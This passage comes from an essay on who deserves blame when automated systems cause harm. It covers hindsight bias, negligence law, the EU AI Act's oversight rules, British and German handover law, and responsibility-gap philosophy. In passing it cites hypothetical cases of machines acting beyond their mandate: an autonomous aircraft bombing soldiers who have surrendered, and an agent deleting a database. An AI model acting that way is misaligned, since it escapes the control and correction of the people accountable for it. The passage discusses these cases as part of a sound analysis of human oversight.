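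The way researchers ask about blame can itself create a shift in it. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes Joo's experiments on AI systems that seem human-like. When people had to divide a fixed amount of blame, they gave the company less if the AI was more human-like. When they rated each party separately, the company's blame didn't fall. People who must divide 100 points can't blame one party more without blaming another less. Courts that divide fault into percentages restrict jurors in the same way, so Nguyen and colleagues' method suits their purpose, but it can't show that a juror came to think better of the company. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick used both methods and found the same pattern with each, which makes their result more secure.

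### Judging after the crash

Participants in these studies usually know that something has gone wrong before they judge anyone. This probably makes them harsher because of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the effect in 1975 by having people read about a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and telling some of them how it had ended. Those who were told an ending rated it as more likely than those who were told nothing did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

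In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence. They asked some people to decide, before any flood, whether a city should pay for flood precautions, and three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. Others considered matching evidence in a mock trial set after a flood, and most of them found the city negligent for not paying for the precautions. Warning people about hindsight made no significant difference.

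A little hindsight bias could reverse the verdict on an operator. In the earlier example where stopping the drone cost $300, Ana was right to ignore the alarm, because the chance of a failure was just under 1 per cent and stopping was worthwhile only above 1.5 per cent. An investigator who knows about the injury and guesses that the chance was 2 per cent, an error of about one percentage point, will conclude that she was wrong.

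Hindsight can also make a hazard seem easier to spot. The timeline of the Tempe crash begins when the radar detects Elaine Herzberg, so a reader knows from the first line where to look. The police officer who later repeated the approach presumably knew that somebody would be there. An operator watching the road would have had to notice Herzberg without that help. The NTSB's estimate of the time available accounts for this better because it includes time to notice her.

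A related tendency, outcome bias, affects how people judge a decision even when they judge the odds correctly. In experiments that Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, people read about a surgeon who decided to carry out a risky operation. They thought less of the decision if the patient died than if the patient lived, although the surgeon knew the same things in both versions. For the same reason, people would probably rate Ana and Ben differently, although both watched the same film while their drones drifted.

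Investigators can reduce both effects by hiding how the flight ended. They could mix the recording of Ana's screen with recordings of uneventful flights, show them to trained operators who don't know which is which, and count how many stop her drone. If most let it fly on, her decision was probably normal. This test would still be slightly unfair to her, since people pay more attention when they know they are being tested.

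### Popular blame and deserved blame

Suppose that 90 per cent of people blamed Ana for failing to stop a drift that lasted half a second, which was too brief for her to stop. If blame requires a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong, those people would be mistaken, no matter how many were surveyed.

The same caution applies to researchers who call the public biased. Beckers and colleagues argue that it may be unreasonable to blame Robyn so heavily, because a person's responsibility should match her ability to control the outcome. This principle resembles the fair opportunity account and is probably right, at least for an attentive driver. But they took it from earlier work, and their questionnaire couldn't have confirmed it. A participant who thinks Robyn accepted the risk when she bought the car disagrees with them about ethics, so answering him requires an ethical argument.

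Common reactions carry some weight in such arguments. Philosophers take seriously that almost everyone excuses John for failing to save the child when sharks would have eaten him first. But readers of that story know every fact that matters, including that the sharks are certain to stop him. In most of the stories about cars, readers must work out for themselves what the driver could have done, and few have much information or experience to judge by. Of Beckers and colleagues' 250 participants, 201 rarely or never drove a partly automated car. A moral judgment is poor evidence about what operators deserve if it would change once people learned some facts about reaction times.

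The ratings are also ambiguous. Beckers and colleagues deliberately asked about responsibility in a broad sense that included causing the crash, being legally liable for it and having had the job of preventing it. Somebody who gives Robyn 80 points may think that she behaved badly, or only that supervising the car was her task and that she owes people an explanation, even if she did nothing wrong. Such a rating therefore does not prove that the public wants to punish operators.

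The public's judgments deserve some weight because they follow sensible distinctions in many of these experiments. People blame whoever steered into the pedestrian, whether human or machine, and they blame a driver less if she has no means of taking control. They go wrong most clearly when a story mentions a switch that the person had no time to use. An account of such an accident should include how many seconds the person had, because readers told only that there was a switch will tend to assume she could have used it.

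## What does the law require of operators and of those who appoint them?

Judges and jurors hear stories much like the ones in those experiments, but they must apply legal tests to them. Most of these tests refer in some way to what the person could have done, though not all measure it as a philosopher would.

### Reasonable care and actual ability

*Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on making traffic law machine-readable, lists what someone suing for negligence usually has to show. She must have suffered harm, the defendant must have owed her a duty of care and breached it, and the breach must have caused the harm reasonably directly. In Ana's case the harm and the duty are easy to establish. The woman's arm is broken, and someone paid to keep a drone from hitting people almost certainly owes a duty of care to the people beneath it. The dispute would be over whether Ana did less than a reasonable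 person in her job would have done, and whether such a person would have stopped the drone in time.

Some defendants can't meet the standard of the reasonable person. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent and experienced one, although she could hardly have driven that well. Hart thought a court should ask two questions before punishing someone: whether a reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken the precaution, and whether this defendant, with her own capacities, could have taken it. A civil court usually asks only the first. One defence of this is that the injured person needs compensation whether or not the defendant could have done better, and that an order to pay damages implies much less blame than a conviction.

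The reasonable-person standard threatens operators less than it threatens learners. A learner can't do what most drivers can, but if an operator gets one second of warning and a person needs three to respond, nobody else in her seat could have stopped the machine either. American courts also generally consider a sudden emergency when deciding whether someone acted reasonably, though this helps an operator less if her job is to watch for emergencies. The bigger danger is that a jury that has never heard of handover times will expect her to have reacted faster than anyone could, so her lawyer may need an expert on reaction times more than a clever legal argument.

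Criminal negligence is more than an ordinary mistake. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes, requires a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would take in the defendant's situation, and Arizona's definition is very similar. About a quarter of the Volvo drivers with classroom training hit the obstacle, so a prosecutor would struggle to call a similar lapse a gross deviation, but watching a film on duty fits the definition much better.

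Because an operator's alleged crime is an omission, the prosecutor also has to show that the operator had a legal duty to act. A job can create this duty. In *R v Pittwood* (1902), an English railway gatekeeper went to lunch and left a level-crossing gate open, and a train hit a hay cart, killing a man. The gatekeeper argued that he owed his duty only to the railway company, but he was convicted of manslaughter.

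Under the Model Penal Code, a person can be guilty of an omission only if she was "physically capable" of the act. This is a legal version of "ought implies can", and it would clear Ana if a dead radio link prevented her from stopping the system. It does little to help an operator whose mind wandered in the sixth hour, because she could still have pressed the button. She would have to argue that she met the standard of care, and her defence would depend on whether the court considers how long people can pay attention.

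### What the AI Act requires

Courts apply those tests after an accident. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also specifies what an overseer must have beforehand. Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, such as software that companies use to sort job applicants or assess borrowers.

Article 14 concerns the design of the system, which is mainly up to the developer (the Act calls it the "provider"). Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must come in a form that enables overseers to:

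- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think that normal use may endanger people, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Those logs could be important evidence for an operator who needs to prove that she pressed the button.

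Together, the two articles cover most of what an overseer needs, beyond a switch, to be able to stop a system in practice, including a safe state, which MCAS and the 737 MAX lacked. The obvious gap is time, as neither article specifies how many seconds an overseer needs or how many systems one person may watch. A strict regulator could read limits on both into "effectively" or "necessary support". A lax one might accept a well-trained employee who has full authority but only two seconds to act.

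The item on automation bias is also weaker than it looks. Classroom warnings didn't stop some of the Volvo drivers from trusting their car too much. But an employer that has warned its overseer can later say she knew about the bias, so the warning might do more to convict her than to help her.

Article 14 also says oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The overseer is therefore left to deal with the failures the engineers couldn't remove, which is close to the irony Bainbridge described in 1983.

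#### When the duties begin

Neither article applies yet. For systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, the duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The list includes employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. For AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028. The EU postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, and advises companies not to plan on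 another extension.

A system put on the market before the date the Act's rules apply to it comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. The omnibus clarifies that this exemption covers a whole model, including units sold later. A private company could therefore keep buying and running an unchanged 2027 model for years, and the employees who oversee it might never benefit from Article 26.

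The omnibus also softened a general duty to train staff. Companies must now support their employees' AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it. But deployers of high-risk systems will still have to ensure that overseers are competent, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

Articles 14 and 26 do not cover most of the machines in the earlier sections. The Act puts cars, aircraft and drones in a separate group of products, to which only a few other provisions apply directly, although the Commission must take the Act's design requirements into account when it writes rules for those industries. Purely military systems are exempt, and an ordinary coding agent is generally not high-risk.

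The omnibus moved machinery into the same group as cars and aircraft. The Commission must write equivalent safety requirements for it, to apply by 2 August 2028. The European Union's list of the parts of the Act that these requirements must reflect includes Article 14, on designing systems for human oversight, but not Article 26, which covers the training and authority of the people who oversee them. The new rules may therefore give a factory robot a proper stop function, while the worker beside it has to rely on other law for her training and her authority to stop it.

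#### The overseer's own liability

The Act leaves open whether an overseer who fails is personally liable. Both articles place duties on providers and deployers, and mention the overseer only as someone they must equip. National courts will have to decide such cases under their own negligence, criminal and employment law.

The EU AI Act could count for or against an operator. If her employer gave her no training and no authority to stop the system, its breach of Article 26 would be good evidence that she had no fair opportunity to prevent the harm. If the employer did everything the article requires, it would be harder for her to claim that she didn't know what to do. The second argument is weaker, because an employer can comply with the wording and still leave her too little time to intervene.

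### Who answers for a car during a handover?

Road law has to account for time because control passes between a person and a moving car. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with this by granting immunity to the "user-in-charge", someone who is in the car and in a position to control it while an authorised self-driving feature does the driving. She commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The immunity doesn't cover her own condition or qualifications, so she can still commit an offence by being drunk.

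It normally ends through a timed request called a transition demand. The car asks her to take control within a set period, and once that period is over she is responsible for the driving, whether or not she has touched the wheel. Under the Act, the government must make rules to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that:

- anyone who might legally be a user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities
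- the period is long enough to prepare and take over
- the car drives safely and legally until the period ends, and then signals again
- the car deals safely with a person who never responds.

If the car breaks the last of these rules, the user-in-charge keeps her immunity for what follows. She also has some protection after she takes over. Suppose control returns to her when the car is already going too fast to stop at a red light. If a careful and competent driver couldn't have stopped either, she has committed no offence.

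This is close to the fair opportunity account, except that in a criminal trial the user-in-charge must prove that the car was driving itself and that the transition period hadn't expired. She could hardly do that without the car's data.

The Act doesn't specify how long the period must be. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) cites a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping that requires at least ten seconds, and asks whether Britain should set a minimum too. A draft UN regulation on automated driving sets no minimum and leaves the manufacturer to justify its choice. Ten seconds was enough for most of the distracted drivers in the German insurers' study to switch off the automation, but not to check their surroundings as well. With a period that short, some competent people would lose their immunity before they knew what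 was around them.

The immunity also excludes people whose task is to watch. A car passes the Act's self-driving test only if it can drive without anyone monitoring it or the road in case they need to intervene immediately. A person using Tesla's Autopilot, or a safety driver like Vasquez, would therefore remain an ordinary driver in British law. Parliament had a sensible reason to draw the line there, since a car that needs watching isn't safe if its driver feels free to read. But the evidence about attention suggests that the people without immunity have a harder job than those who have it.

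Nobody in Britain has this immunity yet. The sections described here were not in force in the official text of May 2026, and the government can't authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in June that the statement would come before it in 2027, in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. The draft statement in the government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), leaves handovers to a wider set of rules. A consultation on those rules is expected around the turn of the year, according to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, by the industry body techUK.

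#### The German duty to notice

Germany has had rules on handovers since 2017. Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas explain in *Automated Vehicles and Third-Party Liability* that the country's Road Traffic Act focuses on the liability of the car's keeper and driver. The keeper, who is usually the owner, pays for injuries up to a limit, even when not at fault. The driver is also liable unless she can show that she wasn't at fault.

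Section 1b of that law lets a driver turn away from the road while the automation is driving, provided she stays alert enough to take over. She must take over without delay if the car prompts her to, or if she realizes, or should realize from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the automation no longer hold. The British immunity has no counterpart to the duty to take over without a prompt.

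Suppose a woman is reading while her car drives itself along a motorway. Overhead signs show that her lane is closed and workers in bright jackets are waving, but the car carries on without prompting her to take over and hits a worker. In Britain she would have committed no driving offence. A German court would have to decide whether the signs and jackets were obvious to someone the law had allowed to read. That question is hard to answer fairly, and hindsight bias would make it harder.

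The British rule avoids the question, but it can protect someone who is to blame. On its wording, the woman would keep her immunity even if she looked up, saw the workers thirty seconds ahead and went back to her book. She would have known of the danger and had time and a working brake, so on the fair opportunity account she would plainly be to blame. The German rule could apply to her. The British rule probably still spares more people from unfair conviction than it excuses for indifference, since such indifference to one's own crash must be rare, but no country has used either rule long enough to find out.

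#### Widen and Koopman's proposal

Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, propose that American states settle the matter for civil claims by statute. The statute would distinguish four modes (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional) and specify when the main responsibility for avoiding harm passes between the human and a "computer driver".

The computer driver that Koopman and Widen describe in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* is a legal fiction that a jury could find negligent whenever it drove less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired human would have. Such a human would have seen the workers on the motorway, so the computer driver would be at fault and a company would have to pay. For the period after a handover, the statute would set out when a jury may find the person contributorily negligent, or partly at fault.

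These limits are meant to protect victims as well as drivers. Widen and Koopman fear that without them, companies could use the complicated interaction between person and machine to avoid paying for driving that would count as negligent in a human. They also argue that existing American criminal law isn't ready for cases like the one in their 2023 paper, *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, in which a car lets its driver look away, then runs a red light and causes a fatal crash without having asked anyone to take over. Their liability scheme is an academic proposal, which they rewrote in 2024 as statutory language that legislatures could adopt.

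#### Watching from a control room

The rules for vehicles with nobody at the wheel are more relevant to Ana's job. The British Act allows the government to license organisations to oversee such journeys, and gives the licence holder general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. Mondaq's *Driverless Trucks And Vans* describes this as responsibility moving further into the organisation. The Department for Transport has asked how many vehicles one remote assistant should support at once, and what rules should govern the assistant's hours. It also thinks the assistant's advice to the car shouldn't be safety-critical, so that a slow answer delays the journey but doesn't hurt anybody.

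Since 2021, Germany has had a similar role, the "technical supervisor", who can remotely deactivate a driverless vehicle or approve a manoeuvre. The vehicle must be able to bring itself to a safe state without her, and the keeper must buy liability insurance that covers her. She can still be at fault, but the insurance would normally pay the injured person.

### Pilots, brokers and soldiers

American aviation law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and gives her final authority over it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, she may break any other flight rule as far as she needs to. An airline pilot also has a licence, recurrent training and legal limits on her hours. If Ana's employer wrote into her contract that she was directly responsible for the drone, that clause would give her a pilot's responsibility without the authority, and would require nothing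 of the employer.

Financial regulators place responsibility first on the firm. Under the US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, a broker must have controls that block orders above preset limits, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The SEC first enforced this rule against Knight Capital, which paid a $12 million penalty. The SEC charged none of the people who had spent 45 minutes looking for the fault in its trading system.

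EU rules that have applied since January 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. Firms must also monitor their trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event, and their compliance staff must be in contact with whoever can use the kill function. This is a much better model for operators than a bare duty to stop the machine, because the firm has to provide the switch, the warning and the person. It may be hard to copy where regulators can't define failure as easily as they can with a numerical trading limit. For example, a drone that drifts over a pavement may only be avoiding a branch.

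The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires these weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The controls must be readily understandable to trained operators, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

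The directive also exempts some weapons from an extra review by senior officials if an operator supervises them. These include weapons that defend bases and ships against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers. There are good military reasons for exempting them, since they mostly shoot at missiles and shells. But the exemption depends on the operator's supervision, and with these weapons she may have only Singer's half-second to intervene.

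Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be held responsible for subordinates' crimes if three main conditions are met. The commander must have had effective control over the forces, known or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures within his or her power". The last condition means that judges must consider what the commander was able to do. In 2018 the court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of controlling troops in another country. The United States hasn't joined the treaty, but its military law has a similar doctrine of command responsibility.

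Command responsibility can apply when an operator deliberately lets a weapon fire on civilians, because she commits a crime that her commander may have been able to prevent. If a weapon mistakes a bus for a tank and its operator has no time to react, the doctrine doesn't apply because no subordinate has committed a crime. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander's own decision to use the weapon there was criminal.

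### Rules that ask for what people can't do

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks oversight rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviews 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials must be free to overrule the machine, and others require "meaningful" human input.

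His first objection is that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. They accept bad recommendations, and when they overrule the software they often make the result worse. His second is that the policies protect flawed systems from criticism. An agency can answer complaints about a faulty risk score by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and the official then takes the blame for mistakes that began with the software. A speaker in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI.

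Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

The experiments on reaction times support his first objection where machines are fast. But most of the policies he reviewed cover slower decisions, such as whether to grant bail or benefits, where the problems are deference to the software and workload. His second objection is harder to test, because nobody knows what the agencies would have done without the rules. Some might have dropped the software, and others might have used it unchecked. The AI Act at least leaves room for his remedy, since a regulator could insist that people can't "effectively" oversee a system until the provider has shown that they catch its faults.

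Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, three American law professors, share many of Green's doubts but diagnose the problem differently. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), they argue that lawmakers often add a person to a system without deciding what the person is for. They list nine roles, including correcting errors, taking over in a breakdown, explaining decisions, protecting the dignity of those affected, slowing the process down and bearing responsibility. Another is the "warm body", whose presence mainly preserves a human job. Each role needs different conditions, and some roles conflict, since a person can't both slow a system down and keep it running quickly. They want lawmakers to choose the role and then make sure the person has what it requires.

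If Ana's role is to prevent collisions, she needs a clear picture, permission to stop flights and more than three seconds. If it is to tell residents and investigators what happened, she needs the logs and a telephone, and her reaction time hardly matters. If her real role is to take the blame, a rule requiring the company to state her role would embarrass it, because few companies would want to write that down. But a company could write "prevents collisions" and change nothing else, so the rule would also have to require the sort of evidence that Green asks for.

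People affected by a system have reason to want to keep a named overseer, even an unreliable one. Suppose software wrongly rejects 100 people for a benefit, and a reviewer catches 20 of the mistakes. Abolishing her post because she misses the other 80 would hurt the 20 people she helps. All 100 would also lose someone they could phone who has the power to reverse the decision and a duty to explain it. Green could agree, since he objects to agencies that rely on reviewers to make a bad system acceptable.

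That defence of the overseer works best for decisions that are slow and reversible. Having a named overseer does not help the woman under Ana's drone in the last second before it hits her. It helps afterwards, when she wants to know what happened, but Ana can explain that without being at fault. The law could also require an explanation from the manager who decided how fast the drone would fly and how much warning its operator would get.

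## If the operator is excused, who answers for the harm?

Suppose investigators clear Ana. She was watching her screen, but the drift lasted one second, and nobody could have stopped the drone in time. The woman on the pavement still has a broken arm. She may reasonably want somebody else to answer for it, but some philosophers think there may be nobody who can.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named this problem in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. He begins with a Mars vehicle that a technician steers from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. The technician had too little control to be responsible, and no one else is responsible either, so society bears the loss. Matthias then gives the vehicle software that learns from the terrain it crosses. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the technician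 can say she never sent it there. The programmer can say that his algorithm was sound and that the vehicle was acting on data it gathered after landing.

Matthias's second example is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so it can't improve without making some mistakes. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall in the long run, but can't predict what the lift will do on a particular day. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for the delay. He doubts that a human supervisor would solve the problem, because the machine may have better information than she does or work too fast for her.

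In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too much of a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. Sparrow also thinks blaming them for its independent choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out, but his orders didn't determine what it chose, so punishing him becomes less fair as such aircraft become more autonomous. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who is too independent for his commander to control fully but too young to answer for what he does.

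Matthias thinks we can't do without learning machines, so morality and law will have to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow thinks a just war requires somebody who can answer for each death, because otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. He therefore considers it unethical to use autonomous weapons. His premise is about killing in war, so banning delivery drones would require a different argument.

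Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think this debate has concentrated on one gap when there are at least four:

- **Culpability:** somebody could have avoided the harm, but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. This is the gap that Matthias described.
- **Moral accountability:** people can't explain to each other what they did and why. A doctor who relies on an opaque program may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
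- **Public accountability:** citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, for example because a private contractor keeps its software secret.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who build or run a system don't realise that preventing harm is their job, or they lack the ability or motivation to do it.

Excusing Ana affects only the first of these. She can still tell the woman what she saw. If nobody at her company thought it was their job to ask whether one operator could stop a drifting drone, the fourth gap existed long before the accident.

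Part of the disagreement is about what responsibility means. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, by Oimann and Tollon, traces this to an older dispute about "reactive attitudes" such as resentment. If a responsible person is somebody it is fair to resent, there may be nobody responsible for the harm to the woman's arm, but there are probably several responsible people if the term means somebody who owes her an explanation.

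### Who gave Ana so little time?

Ana is innocent, but other people may not be, because they made the decisions that left her without a chance. Somebody decided how fast drones should move near pavements. If that person had halved the speed and the drone had drifted half as fast, Ana would have had ten seconds of warning instead of the five in the first version of her story. The drone needs at most two seconds to stop, so she would have had at least eight seconds to act instead of three.

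Somebody also decided how long Ana's shifts should be and whether a second person should watch with her. An engineer chose the alarm's sensitivity, which determined how many false alarms Ana would hear for each real one. An executive decided to fly drones over streets before anyone had tested whether operators could stop one in time. These people had weeks to think, and they could have asked for more information or waited. They meet the usual tests of control and knowledge much better than Ana does.

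Matthias could reply that none of them could have predicted this drift, but people can be careless without knowing exactly what will happen. A builder who leaves a trench uncovered is careless even though he can't predict who will fall in. Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote, saying that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He calls this "a different point", but for an injured passenger it is the main one. He also dismisses statistics, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts work well doesn't guarantee anything about a particular lift. But if a company makes 10,000 flights a week and knows that one in 10,000 goes wrong, it has decided to accept about one failure a week. It can fairly be held responsible for that decision even if it doesn't know which flight will fail. Sparrow also concedes in a footnote that other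 people may be responsible for the circumstances in which an autonomous agent acts.

*An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems* (Smart, Grimm and Hartzog, 2021) suggests how a court could find fault in these earlier decisions. Developers can't fully control what a complex machine does, but they can control how well they test it and how clearly they explain its limits. The same is true of businesses that buy the technology and adapt it for their users. The paper lists four kinds of failure, each of which could have led to Ana's accident. The developer may not have told her company that the drone's sensors can mistake a wet pavement for a lawn. The company may have asked for a drone that "avoids people" and received one that avoids only people who are standing still. Perhaps nobody tested the drone in gusts beside a wall, or nobody told Ana how long a typical drift lasts. Each of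 these could be somebody's fault even if nobody foresaw the accident.

The word "autonomous" can make the human decisions behind a system's actions harder to see. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) point out that engineers use the word for a system that runs without instructions at each step, while philosophers who follow Kant use it for a being that can give itself moral laws. People who confuse the two meanings may treat "the agent decided to delete the database" as a full explanation, although a human set the agent's permissions, designed its training and authorised its use.

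A better argument for the gap is that fault may be spread too thinly. Suppose the developer described the sensor problem on page 212 of the manual. The route planner relied on a regulator's approval, the manager kept shifts within the legal limit, and the engineer made the alarm oversensitive because missing a failure seemed worse than a false alarm. Each did something roughly reasonable, but together they gave Ana an impossible job. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that bureaucracies and companies had it before machines could learn. No single employee may deserve much blame, but this hardly excuses the company, which was responsible for making these decisions fit together.

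*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Ana's company could have either problem. Somebody may be at fault without anyone being able to tell who, and better records would help with that. Or the person who is supposed to have control may not have it, which better records would confirm but not fix.

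### Meaningful human control

Many people who worry about these gaps want "meaningful human control", a phrase that became popular in debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a philosophical definition with two conditions, tracking and tracing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply this definition to all four gaps.

Tracking requires the whole system of machine, people and rules to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Suppose everyone at Ana's company agrees that the safety of passers-by matters more than punctuality, but on windy days the software gives more weight to the delivery deadline and the drones keep descending. Tracking fails because the drones respond to the wrong reason. If strong wind reliably made the drones return, the system would track the right reason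 in this respect, even if Ana had fallen asleep.

Tracing requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design or use understands what the system can and can't do. The same person must also recognise that they may have to answer for what it does, and be able to fulfil that role. Suppose the engineers know that gusts make the drone drift but think that accidents are the operator's concern. Ana worries about accidents, but nobody has told her about the drift. Tracing fails because no one person has both the knowledge and the motivation. The company could train Ana and give her enough time to act, or it could put the chief engineer in charge of deciding when it is too windy to fly.

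On this account, a stop button isn't enough for control, and live supervision isn't always necessary. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say a driverless car could be under meaningful human control without a supervisor if it ran in its own lane with machine-readable signs and few unexpected events.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also use the account to criticise the outcome of the Uber case in Tempe. The authorities treated Vasquez as the person in control because the car would have responded if she had braked. But the car's behaviour also depended on Uber's plan to develop unfinished technology on public roads, and on Arizona's wish to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think it fair, at least provisionally, to attribute some moral culpability to both Uber and Arizona, and say that both owed the victim's relatives and the public an explanation.

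The word "relevant" is the account's weak point, because tracking doesn't settle whose reasons should take priority. Ana's customers want their parcels quickly, the shareholders want cheap flights and people on the pavement want to be safe, and a drone can't satisfy all of them. A company could also claim to meet the tracing condition by giving an employee a two-day course and the title of head of safety. The account is more useful to somebody designing a system than to a judge who has to decide what happened in a particular case.

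### Answering for harm without being at fault

The philosopher Trystan Goetze argues that computing professionals should take responsibility for harm their systems cause, even when they are not to blame, because they are "morally entangled" with what they build. Parents are in a similar position when their small child breaks a neighbour's vase. They may have done nothing wrong, but the neighbour would rightly expect more of them than of a stranger.

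The philosopher Maximilian Kiener thinks that people can take responsibility at will, much as they can give consent. He rejects Champagne and Tonkens's "blank check", in which a commander accepts blame in advance. In his view, a person can take on answerability rather than blame, either before or after the harm. This avoids the problem that nobody can become guilty by signing a contract.

Voluntary answerability is open to abuse, though, because a company can choose the volunteer. Ana would be the easiest choice for the company. Goetze's argument supports a better choice, since it applies to people who shaped the system, and Ana shaped almost none of it. The woman would also learn more from the head of flight planning, and an apology would mean more from somebody who can make the drones fly more slowly.

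Sometimes nobody is to blame for an accident. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of this view by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everybody took reasonable precautions. We accept this, and Simpson and Müller think we can accept it with robots too, provided that the technology lowers the total risk, keeps the risk to each person small, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

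They are surely right about some accidents. If a freak gust throws a carefully designed drone at somebody, insisting on a culprit would only hurt an innocent person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept this, but they doubt that anybody yet knows what reasonable care means for AI, as engineers do for bridges. They also worry that engineers would decide for themselves what is feasible and then sincerely conclude that they had done enough. For similar reasons, courts have become less willing to let doctors alone decide what counts as medical negligence. "Nobody was to blame" can be a fair conclusion, but only after somebody has examined the planners, managers and developers as well as Ana.

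### Should somebody be there to answer?

The international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini want human control over weapons to work as an "accountability attractor". If a weapon kills civilians in a way its commander could not have foreseen, a court may be unable to convict him, and the programmers can say they played a small part and could not have tested the weapon for every battlefield. Amoroso and Tamburrini think compensation from the state would not replace a conviction, because a payment doesn't condemn the crime.

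They therefore want a person to have enough control over each attack to meet the conditions for guilt if the attack were criminal. By default, a human should select the target or choose one from the software's suggestions. Looser supervision would need international agreement, and might suit a gun that only shoots down incoming shells. This proposal is attractive to anyone who might be attacked, because relatives of those killed have a better claim to justice if a person decided to launch the attack than if the machine did.

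One objection is that this invites scapegoating, because a person can attract blame without deserving it. Elish's moral crumple zone is in effect an accountability attractor who lacks control over the system. When some mock jurors could no longer blame an AI system, they moved its share of the fault to the user or the victim, so a company could benefit from keeping a person involved in operating the system.

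Amoroso and Tamburrini can answer that their proposal rules this out. They worry that faster weapons will make supervision a formality, and an operator with half a second to override a gun doesn't have the control they require. But putting somebody's name on a form is much easier than giving her real control, which may require slower machines and more staff. An army or company that wants to blame its operator should first have to show that she had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm.

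### Who pays for the broken arm?

The injured woman would first think of suing Ana's employer, because in many legal systems an employer must pay for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. This rule, called vicarious liability, helps victims because companies usually have more money than their employees.

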